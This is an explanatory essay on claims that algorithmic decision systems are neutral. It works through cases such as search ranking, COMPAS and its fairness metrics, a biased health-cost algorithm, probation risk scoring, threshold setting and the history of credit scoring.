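# Claims of AI neutrality in politics and institutions: how they are used, what they hide and how they can be tested

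## What does it mean to call a decision system neutral?

Governments, courts, lenders, employers and online platforms use software to score, rank and sort people and information. When someone disputes a result, the institution often justifies using the system with a neutrality claim, which is a statement that the system is impartial, objective, unbiased or free of politics. Such claims are older than computers. People argue over them partly because they disagree about the facts of particular systems, and partly because they use the word "neutral" to make at least five different assertions.

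In December 2016, the top Google result for the question "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page by the neo-Nazi group Stormfront arguing that it did not. A Google spokesperson said that a high ranking was not an endorsement, because algorithms calculated each page's relevance from hundreds of factors. Later that month, Google changed its algorithm and demoted the page. Two years later, members of Congress from both parties accused the company of political favouritism, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told them that Google delivered results "in a neutral way". *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2024) discusses both episodes. People at Google had chosen to rank pages by relevance rather than truth. A page denying the Holocaust is relevant to the question of whether it happened, so it could rank highly even if nobody at Google chose that page.

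### How a scoring system works

Systems that decide about people mostly work by scoring. In her 2017 essay *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil gives the example of a California group that received reports of suspected child abuse. It had too few caseworkers to visit every family and wanted software to help choose which ones to visit.

Such a system starts from past data, here the records of earlier calls and of what investigators later found. The designer, the person or company that builds it, picks a target variable, a measurable outcome that stands in for what the institution cares about. Because much abuse leaves no record, the target might be a confirmed finding within a year of the call. A statistical procedure then searches the past data for combinations of inputs associated with the target and uses them to give each new call a score, such as an estimated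 12% chance of a confirmed finding. A caseworker visits the family only if the score is above a set threshold. The threshold is usually set by the deployer, the agency, court, lender or employer that uses the system on people and decides what follows from its output. For COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, the designer is the company Northpointe (now Equivant) and the deployers are American courts.

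O'Neil asks how many false alarms one missed case is worth, and the agency needs an answer to decide when to investigate. If M is the harm of missing an abused child, F is the harm of investigating an innocent family, and p is the score, a visit makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). The past data do not contain M or F, so the agency has to judge how they compare. An agency that thinks the two errors are equally bad should visit families with scores above 50%, while one that thinks a missed case is nine times as bad should visit those above 10%. Both can use the same model with the same accuracy, but only the second would visit a family with a 12% score.

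### Five senses of the word

An agency that called its hotline software neutral might mean any of the following.

| Sense | What the speaker asserts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | The system receives no forbidden trait, such as race | The list of inputs, and a check on whether the permitted inputs together predict the trait |
| Like treatment | People with the same inputs get the same result | Repeated runs on identical cases, and records of when staff overrode the output |
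| Validation | Scores match what later happens | Scores set against outcomes for people outside the original data, group by group |
| Disinterest | Nobody's private stake moves the result | Contracts, revenues and design records, and a look at who gains from the errors |
| Political balance | The system favours no party or side | Results for matched cases from each side, with a stated rule for what counts as a side |

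Blindness and like treatment are the easiest kinds of neutrality to demonstrate, since an input list and a few repeated runs provide most of the evidence needed, and speakers often offer them as proof of the other kinds. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in 2020 that machine-learning algorithms are formulas that "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status". *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) quotes the line as an expression of the view that algorithms cannot be biased. The line may well be right about the inputs, but a permitted input can be a proxy that carries information about a forbidden one.

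*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) uses alphabetical order to show how a rule can ignore race and still disadvantage one group. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically, then ran short of teachers. Children whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The rule took no account of race and treated similar names the same way. Stinson also describes an exam hall where students were seated alphabetically and all but one of about 80 were Asian. Nobody there was disadvantaged, because the desks and lighting were as good as everyone else's. In Toronto, alphabetical order caused harm because there weren't enough teachers for every class.

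Validation is useful, but it tests only how well the score matches the target variable. Courts have data on rearrests, not on crimes, so a tool that predicts its target well may be predicting police behaviour along with the defendant's. There is also more than one way to measure the match. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson recounts in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* how the news organisation ProPublica examined over seven thousand uses of COMPAS in 2016. It found that the tool falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Computer scientists then proved that three fairness measures (equal accuracy of the scores within each group, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates) cannot all hold at once unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, the share of people who have the predicted outcome.

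A hypothetical example shows the conflict. Of 1,000 defendants in one group, 500 will reoffend; of 1,000 in another, 300 will. Suppose the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group, it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would not reoffend. In the second, it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17%. A seller can truthfully advertise that both 60% rates are the same across groups, and a critic can truthfully report that people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

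Software is trivially disinterested because it has no money to gain, but it is a mistake to assume that its owner is disinterested too. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping service above rival services that deserved a higher place. Google gained from this ranking even though the program had no stake in it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) makes the same point about what designers leave out: a ride-hailing platform records cars, prices and driver ratings, but probably not whether the drivers are happy, which their union would want to know. Rehak adds that the hidden assumptions in such systems almost certainly favour the designer. This is a good reason to check for such assumptions, but the examples do not establish how often they favour the designer.

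Political balance poses its own difficulty because someone must choose what to balance, such as candidates or parties. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and picks at random. If it draws among the six, a Republican gets the interview two times in three. If it first draws a party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The first lottery gives the candidates equal chances and the second gives the parties equal chances, but neither does both. Companies that promise politically balanced chatbots face the same problem.

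### Why institutions turn to numbers

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, in *Objectivity* (2007), date one form of the wish to keep human will out of results to the mid-nineteenth century. They call it mechanical objectivity, the ideal of gaining knowledge through a procedure or instrument that leaves no room for the observer's judgement. Earlier makers of scientific atlases had drawn the perfect leaf or skeleton, correcting the flaws of individual specimens, and regarded this correction as their skill. Their successors came to distrust it. The physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical figures, setting uneven drawings aside as mistakes. When he photographed the splashes in the 1890s, he found that they were irregular. An instrument that cannot make such corrections is appealing for this reason, although a person still decides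 where to point it.

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak politically to insist on their own judgement. A central case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. The Corps developed elaborate rules for weighing costs against benefits while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects, and a published method was easier to defend than an engineer's opinion. French state engineers, who had high status and secure posts, also used calculations but kept far more discretion.

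Porter's thesis fits Pichai's appearance before Congress rather well. It fits the California hotline less well, since the hotline wanted a score because it was short of staff. The Corps also differed from many present-day deployers in that its opponents could redo its calculations. O'Neil reports that thousands of teachers evaluated by a statistical model were told "it's math, you wouldn't understand it". An institution that can give this answer gets the authority of following a rule without showing the rule to its opponents. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) traces the idea of fair algorithms from the seventeenth century to the present, and describes a corporate-sponsored research field that is trying to settle mathematical definitions of fairness ahead of regulation, or in place of it. Porter's officials also wrote rules for themselves in anticipation of outside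 control.

"Mathwashing" is the current word for abusing the authority of mathematics. People usually trace the term to Fred Benenson, a former vice-president of data at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, who gave an interview about it in 2016. *Handwashing and mathwashing* (Rycroft-Smith and Macey, 2020) defines it as justifying a course of action by appealing to mathematical authority, which a person can do in good faith. The paper was written as British ministers cited epidemic models to explain their Covid policy. The software developer Maciej Cegłowski made a harsher charge about lending, recorded in Willison (2019). He said that firms use machine learning as "money laundering for bias", to escape rules that bind everyone else. Because that charge is about motive, it needs evidence about the firm as well as about its model.

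### Can an algorithm be free of values?

*The Technology of Outrage* examines the simplest argument that machines are neutral: algorithms are mathematical abstractions, mathematical abstractions cannot be biased, so algorithms cannot be biased. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, gave a more careful version in a reply to O'Neil. He argued that neither a checkers program nor matrix multiplication poses a moral dilemma, and that moral questions arise when an algorithm is applied. Stinson answers that "algorithm" can also mean a set of rules for a specific task, and that rules that are harmless in the abstract can discriminate when used for a task. The two views are close, because institutions only ever deploy algorithms for particular tasks. Watney's point is therefore correct but doesn't support a court or a lender that calls its own system neutral. Watney himself wants governments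 to publish the code of any algorithm that helps to take away someone's civil rights.

Johnson asks whether even an ideal engineer, with no prejudices and no employer to please, could build a value-free system. A system that learns from data uses cases it has seen to draw conclusions about cases it hasn't. Any finite set of cases fits more than one conclusion, so the engineer has to add assumptions. Philosophers of science call the serious version of neutrality the value-free ideal. Under this ideal, the engineer may add only assumptions that serve truth, such as accuracy, consistency, breadth and simplicity, and must exclude social and political values.

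Johnson raises two objections from feminist philosophy of science. One, from Helen Longino, is that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of value. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson interprets the single dose as the result of a preference for simplicity in a society that treated the male body as standard. A defender of the value-free ideal could fairly reply that the dose also fails on accuracy, since it was wrong for half the patients. But the defender has no value-free rule for deciding how much simplicity to give up for accuracy, a trade-off that model builders make constantly.

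The argument from inductive risk is stronger. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson's example is software that recognises human shapes, where 70% accuracy is tolerable for switching on office lights but not for steering a car around pedestrians. The hotline's M and F express the same idea in symbols. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. Northpointe's guide for practitioners takes a similar position, placing the COMPAS score in the first of five stages and leaving interpretation and planning to staff. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that the figure is right, and a wrong figure can also do harm.

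Johnson leaves that exchange open, and even allows that a computer may come closer than a human scientist to the ideal reasoner Jeffrey needs. Johnson's conclusion rests instead on the fact that most deployed systems go on to classify people. That seems right. If a designer's system outputs only a probability, Jeffrey's defence protects the designer fairly well, but only by making the deployer responsible for the value judgement, so the deployer can no longer say that the machine decided.

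Phillips-Brown argues that a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. An agency whose legal aim is to save as many lives as possible with a vaccine, for example, is not neutral if it withholds doses from provinces because of the party that governs them. On this account, a neutral algorithm would need an aim that determines every output, so that the designer has nothing to decide on other grounds. Sorting letters by date of arrival comes close to meeting this condition.

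Most aims are less precise than that. A search for "hurricane" might return one page that explains in detail how hurricanes form and another that covers the famous ones. Relevance has several dimensions, including popularity and informativeness, and the idea of relevance doesn't determine how to weigh them. Knowing the searcher's purpose sometimes helps, but a curious child has no purpose definite enough to settle the weights. Choosing the weights at random fails for the same reason the newspaper's lottery did. The same problem arises when a court tool combines the risk of flight and the risk of reoffending into one number, or when a child-welfare agency must decide whether "high risk" begins at 10%, 20% or 50%. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is impossible for many algorithmic systems, if not most. The search argument assumes that some pages are incomparable in relevance, which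 a few philosophers dispute. The threshold argument is stronger because it holds even when everyone agrees on how to measure the risk.

The account's weak point is the word "aim", since an operator can describe an aim so loosely that almost anything serves it. Phillips-Brown's remedy is to specify whether the aim is the one an operator states or the one it intends. A search engine that secretly protects a party may serve its intended aim but not its stated one. A system can also serve its aim and still be unfair. The Toronto boards' sorting, for example, was perfectly neutral with respect to alphabetical order. Google's demotion of the Stormfront page departed from neutrality if the aim was still relevance alone, but few people would want it undone.

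Phillips-Brown therefore separates two roles for outside values. Values complement an aim when they fill a gap it leaves open. Someone's values must always fill such gaps in these systems, so the useful complaint is about whose values they are. Values override an aim when they push a result against it, as Google's commercial interest did in the shopping case. An operator can avoid this, and a critic who knows the stated aim can sometimes detect it.

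## Which choices do people still make when a computer decides?

If an institution's aim leaves choices open that someone has to make based on their values, a critic needs to know what those choices are and who makes them. A system that scores people involves at least seven. Designers and deployers rarely make them in order, and they often revisit an early choice after seeing the results of a later one. The table lists the choices in order, from the institution's goal to what happens to a person.

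| Choice | Question it settles | Who usually makes it | An interest it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Which recorded outcome stands in for the goal? | Designer, sometimes with the deployer | Whoever pays for the outcome, such as an insurer |
| Training data | Whose past cases does the model draw on? | Designer, limited by what the deployer's staff once recorded | An agency that wants to use records it already owns |
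| Permitted inputs | Which facts about a person can change the score? | Designer and deployer, within the law | Officials who want a particular factor to count |
| Model | Which of several accurate formulas goes live? | Designer | A seller that wants a cheap or secret method |
| Fairness measure | Which gap between groups counts as unfair? | Designer, auditor or critic | The side that the chosen test favours |
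| Threshold | How high a score triggers action? | The deployer's leadership | Managers short of staff, or officials afraid of blame |
| Action | What happens to a person above the threshold? | Lawmakers, deployer and front-line staff | The public, the institution or the person flagged |

In government, the third column is often wrong in practice. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) reviews how American local governments get their software. Administrative law often requires an agency to record its reasons and involve the public when it makes a substantive policy decision, but these duties often don't apply to purchasing. An agency that buys a scoring tool as if it were office equipment can therefore leave the vendor, rather than any official, to choose the target and the error trade-offs.

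Stating the goals openly helps but may not be enough. In 2017 Boston's school district offered $15,000 for the best algorithm to redesign its bus routes and school start times. It published its aims, which included fairer start times for poorer and minority families, and kept the final decision for itself. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a plan that met the aims, but families objected fiercely to the disruption, and the district abandoned part of the plan. The district had asked people in general terms what they wanted from school buses, but had not let them see or adjust the trade-offs in the model.

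### Target variable: health cost and health need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely sold product at a large academic hospital. The team had the software's inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers very rarely get. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

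The designer had left race out of the inputs. The target variable was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which the software predicted well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

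An accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were, because they generated about $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions. The researchers tested the designer's choice more directly by training three new models that differed only in the target they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the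 highest-scoring group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The drawback was that patients picked by the chronic-conditions model accounted for only 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those picked by the total-cost model.

An insurer would care about that difference, and the programme existed partly to save money, so cost was an understandable target. It was also commonly used in the industry. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the problem, and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. At a given score, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%. The change did not require adding race to the inputs or inventing a new statistical method.

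Santa Clara County in California faced a similar choice about housing. Its Silicon Valley Triage Tool uses records from seven agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services the most in the next year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. The tool's creators described it as "a fair, objective tool for triage". Levy and colleagues accept that the target may be justifiable, since high cost may go with high need, and savings could pay for other people's help. But a young person who costs little now and would suffer for decades gets a low score. The word "objective" can describe the forecast of cost, but not the decision to house people in order of cost.

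### Whose records, and which facts?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model drew on records from welfare offices, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), mental health services and the county jail. These records do not show therapy that a family pays for privately. Levy and colleagues quote the political scientist Virginia Eubanks as saying the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". A related fault was that the model was built to predict a second report about the same child and the child's placement in foster care. It therefore predicted what neighbours would report and what the agency and the courts would do, rather than whether abuse or neglect had occurred.

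Better data collection could fill in the missing families, but it would not help where the records are complete and the past they describe was unjust. Green and Viljoen (2020) make this point about crime-prediction software in *Algorithmic Realism*. They argue that a designer who keeps existing definitions of crime and methods of policing makes a political choice as much as one who changes them, though only the second looks political. They're right that both are choices, but their argument doesn't establish which definition a designer should adopt. A designer who substituted their own would have less authority than the legislature that wrote the old one.

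Some of the choices that shape a tool's data were made by staff who left long ago. *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (Ritter, 2013) describes a tool that the criminologists Geoffrey Barnes and Jordan Hyatt built for Philadelphia's probation department using six databases. It sorts new probationers into high, moderate and low risk, where high means likely to commit a serious crime, such as murder, rape or aggravated assault, within two years. Barnes and Hyatt warn that any such archive reflects retired staff's decisions about what to carry over from older systems. The tool also used criminal histories from Philadelphia alone, so a person who was dangerous elsewhere could easily be rated low risk.

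The version introduced in 2011 used 12 inputs, including earlier jail stays, the years since the last serious offence and the person's ZIP code. Critics said a ZIP code can be a proxy for race in a city as segregated as Philadelphia. Barnes answered that two offenders with the same data would be scored the same way, wherever they lived. That doesn't meet the objection, because people in different ZIP codes don't have the same data.

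The team chose the candidate inputs partly through negotiation and partly through a statistical procedure. The method, called a random forest, averages the results of hundreds of decision trees and can ignore inputs that don't help, so the team could test factors that officials cared about even when the criminologists expected little from them. Barnes said this helped the department's staff feel that the researchers were listening and support the project. Including these factors probably did little harm to accuracy.

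### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Even after the target, data and inputs are fixed, a designer can usually choose from many models that are about equally accurate but decide individual cases differently. This is called model multiplicity.

Imagine a lender that tests two models on 1,000 past applicants whose repayment records it knows. Model A gives more weight to steady employment, and model B to rent payments. Both are right about 750 people and both are wrong about 150. Of the remaining 100, A is right about 50 and B about the other 50. Each model is therefore 80% accurate, but they give opposite answers for 100 people. An applicant with a gap between jobs and a perfect rent record might get a loan from B and a refusal from A. If the lender uses A, telling this applicant that the data required a refusal is misleading.

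The disputed cases may also be spread unevenly across groups. Suppose 60 of the 100 disputed applicants belong to a minority group, and A would approve 15 of them and B the other 45. If each model approves 50 disputed applicants in total, choosing B lets the lender approve 30 more minority applicants with the same number of loans and the same accuracy. The argument that lenders have a duty to look for less discriminatory models rests on this possibility. A designer who stops at the first good model is also making a choice, perhaps without knowing the alternatives.

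A model's measured accuracy also depends on which cases the designer tests it on. Philadelphia's model put 66% of people in the right one of its three categories when tested on the cases its builders had used to construct it, but only 58% on a separate set of cases from 2001. It identified 61% of the serious reoffenders in the first set and 35% in the second. The older cases may have differed in other ways, but a buyer who saw only the first set of figures would expect too much of the model.

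### Fairness measure: the COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a single identity that explains why fairness measures conflict when base rates differ:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For a tool that predicts reoffending, the terms are these:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.
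- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

The identity comes from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend cancels N and gives the false positive rate.

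In a hypothetical example, a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags are true positives (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of the actual positives (an FNR of 0.4).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffenders missed | 200 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Other people flagged by mistake | 200 | 80 |
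| Share of flags that are correct | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The designer can't remove the gap without giving up something else. If group A's false positive rate fell to 10% and the PPV stayed at 60%, the tool would flag only 125 people in that group, 75 of them correctly, and miss 425 of the 500 reoffenders. If the data allowed an accurate enough model, the tool could instead still catch 300 reoffenders in group A with only 50 wrong flags. But a flag would then be right 86% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, and members of group B could complain that the tool flagged them on weaker evidence.

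The 2016 argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was about which measure to judge it by. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* looked at its errors. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and was later renamed Equivant, looked at its positive predictive value, the share of defendants scored as higher risk who went on to reoffend. That share was about the same for both races. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the journalists chose statistics that ignore the difference in reoffending rates between the two groups. Other researchers found that Black and white defendants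 with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

These findings can all be true at once. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal PPVs for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates. One side looked at how often flags were right, which matters to a judge with a flagged defendant in court, while the other looked at how often people who would not reoffend were flagged anyway, which matters to those defendants.

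The identity partly supports the company, because it shows that unequal error rates need not come from a flaw peculiar to COMPAS, but those rates can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants rated high-risk a longer sentence than those rated low-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average gap between the groups' sentences is the extra sentence length multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months, people in group A of the example who would not reoffend serve 3.6 months more on average than such people in group B.

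Later analysis ruled out some simple explanations for the imbalance in errors that ProPublica found. The imbalance remains at a much higher threshold than the one ProPublica used, which critics had called too low. Criminal history explains part of it. The odds of a false high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the current charge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how the journalists had assembled their two-year data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but it distorted the predictive values, which the company relied on.

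Both sides also relied on records of detected crime, but American police clear fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. The base rates of 50% and 20% in the example could come from two groups that reoffend equally often, if police detected every reoffender in group A and two in five in group B. No fairness measure calculated from those records would reveal this difference in detection.

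### Threshold: setting the price of a mistake

The child-abuse hotline's rule for when to visit a family works for any system that produces a probability. If C_FP measures how bad a false positive is and C_FN how bad a false negative is, the deployer should flag a person when the probability exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, compared with 50% when the two are equally bad. The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that correct decisions have no downside and that a given mistake is equally bad whoever it affects. The last assumption is often false. For example, a college that flags students at risk of dropping out makes a much worse mistake if it misses one who is failing courses than if it misses one who is leaving to run a well-funded start-up.

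Philadelphia's officials decided that a false negative was 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. In a simple yes-or-no system, that ratio would put the cut-off at 28%. Chouldechova cites estimates for criminal justice ranging from 2.6 to more than 15, and a ratio of 15 would put the cut-off at about 6%. Crime data can't determine which ratio is right. Barnes, a designer of the system, insisted that the choice belonged to the agency's leaders rather than statisticians, because the leaders "must decide what level of accuracy they can live with". But they feel a missed murder much more than a needless year of close supervision, which falls on the probationer.

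The number of probationers labelled high risk also depended partly on staffing. After weeks of studying caseloads, the officials settled on about 15%. Ritter reports that, according to Barnes, practitioners had objected that they could not have 35% of their cases under intensive supervision. The cost ratio changed between versions of the model as the department became able to handle more high-risk cases. Setting the threshold by staffing is a sensible way to ration officers' time, but it would be a poor reason to lock someone up, and a judge can't tell from the label alone which kind of reasoning produced it.

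Institutions can also gather evidence about the harm detention does. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short spells in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. A different survey might give a different answer, but this one shows how much a detention threshold can change when someone considers the harm to the person detained.

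### What a high score sets off

The same score can bring a person help or punishment. American federal probation officers use a tool called the PCRA to decide who should get support to reduce reoffending. If a high score brings extra help, a group with more false positives gets more of that help, but if it brings a longer sentence, the same errors harm that group. A fairness measure therefore can't be interpreted until someone says what the score is for.

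In Philadelphia, people labelled high-risk were assigned officers with smaller caseloads and had more frequent contact with them. Ritter notes that closer supervision also makes officers more likely to notice technical violations, such as a breach of reporting rules, which can lead to custody. Someone wrongly labelled high-risk could therefore be jailed without committing a new crime. The project tested how well the tool predicted, but not whether the supervision prevented anything.

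Front-line staff then make choices of their own. Doctors in the hospital study saw patients' records alongside the scores and could have corrected for the target's bias, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the sickest patients within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Judges can have larger effects. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Narayanan reports Stevenson's finding that Black and white defendants within the same county saw similar gains, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones. Testing the scores alone could not have revealed this disparity.

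Courts have used this human step to defend the tools. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing but not treat them as decisive. When a result embarrasses the institutions that use these tools, they sometimes blame the algorithm instead. Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of front-line workers, and staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right". Levy and colleagues point out that it had worked as designed, applying the rules that Stanford's decision-makers had given it.

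### Is it easier to inspect a model than a person?

None of this shows that people decide better without software. A probation officer or a loan manager also picks a goal, relies on an incomplete memory of past cases, gives some facts more weight than others and sets a cutoff, usually without writing any of it down. Barnes gives the example of an officer who dislikes a probationer for resembling someone who hurt one of the officer's relatives.

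Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein build a legal argument on this comparison in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). When an employer turns down a woman, a court may need to know whether her sex affected the decision. The hiring manager can lie, or may not know. Nobody can rerun the manager's judgement with only the applicant's sex changed. If the woman's lawyers produce statistics on past hiring, the manager can reply that the rejected candidates had weaknesses the files don't show.

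A designer, by contrast, has to state a target, assemble a data set and specify the inputs before building a model. An investigator who obtains these can change one input and rerun the model thousands of times, or retrain it on a different target and see how much of the gap between groups disappears. Being unable to read the model's inner workings matters less when the investigator can test what it does. The four scholars add that automation forces an institution to be specific about trade-offs that managers can otherwise leave vague, such as how much accuracy it would give up for a more equal result. They say the law must make institutions keep the records and open them to scrutiny for these benefits to follow.

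The hospital study, which Mullainathan co-wrote, supports this argument about as well as any example could. The researchers measured a racial gap, found its cause, tried other prediction targets and helped the manufacturer remove most of the gap. It's hard to imagine anyone doing the same within a year or two for the unrecorded habits of several thousand doctors. But Obermeyer and colleagues stress that their access was unusual, because companies generally keep such algorithms private and researchers have to study them from the outside. When a vendor refuses to hand over its training data, its software loses most of the advantage that the argument claims for it. The case for automation as a route to accountability is therefore strong only for systems that outsiders can inspect, which rules out many of them.

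In a 2026 essay, Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, grants that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions. But he argues that this ease of measurement has drawn attention to the wrong thing. Even if ProPublica had found identical error rates for Black and white defendants, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, based on a score that defendants find hard to understand or challenge. On this view, asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole system of officials, rules, appeals and software.

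Narayanan also points to the record of the past decade, in which companies and governments have often fixed a disparity when someone could show them a discriminatory model. They have been much slower to provide explanations and appeals, which need paid staff and so reduce the savings from automation. Some disputes have no technical answer. In 2016 Amazon chose the neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an eligible neighbourhood. Researchers can supply a fairness measure to justify almost any remedy, from none to full equality. How far a retailer must make up for a country's history of segregation is a political question, and Narayanan would leave it to public debate.

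The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and his co-authors write about proving discrimination, and a tool that helps do this is valuable even if it can't show whether pretrial detention is just. Narayanan's argument is weaker as a comparison between software and human officials, because most of the institutional harms he describes also occur where officials use no software. It is strongest against an institution that publishes a clean bias audit as though it settled every other question.

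There is disagreement about when an institution should state its values. A model needs a target at the start, along with a ratio for how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators mostly can't rank their values in the abstract and find out what they prefer by comparing actual policies. Philadelphia's officials did something similar when they reviewed draft models and sent them back. Software makes such comparisons easy. Before choosing one of five thresholds, a court could see how many people each would jail, how many of those people would have stayed out of trouble, and how many crimes each would miss.

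## How did credit scoring come to be accepted as impartial?

Consumer lenders were among the first institutions to replace a person's judgement with a score. Before that, according to Josh Lauer's history *Creditworthy* (2017), an American department store's credit manager interviewed each customer, noted their dress and manner, and asked the local credit bureau for its file, which might hold press cuttings about arrests or divorces. The manager used this information to judge the customer's character, capacity to pay and capital.

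The economist David Durand tried a statistical alternative in 1941. In *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing*, he compared about 7,200 good and bad loans and worked out a points formula from the differences. He found that women were better risks than men, although many lenders were wary of lending to them. In 1956 the engineer William Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac and Company, now called FICO, and two years later they built a scorecard for a finance company, American Investment.

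To build a scorecard, a designer took a sample of old loans, looked for answers on the application form that separated good payers from bad, and gave each answer points. Suppose owning a home earns 20 points, five years in the same job earns 12, a bank account earns 10, and the lender requires 30. A homeowner with a bank account just passes, while a tenant with a bank account and five years in the same job gets 22 and fails. A junior clerk could do this sum in a minute, so lenders could handle more applications at lower cost. They could also hold every branch to one policy and lend more or less by moving the cut-off.

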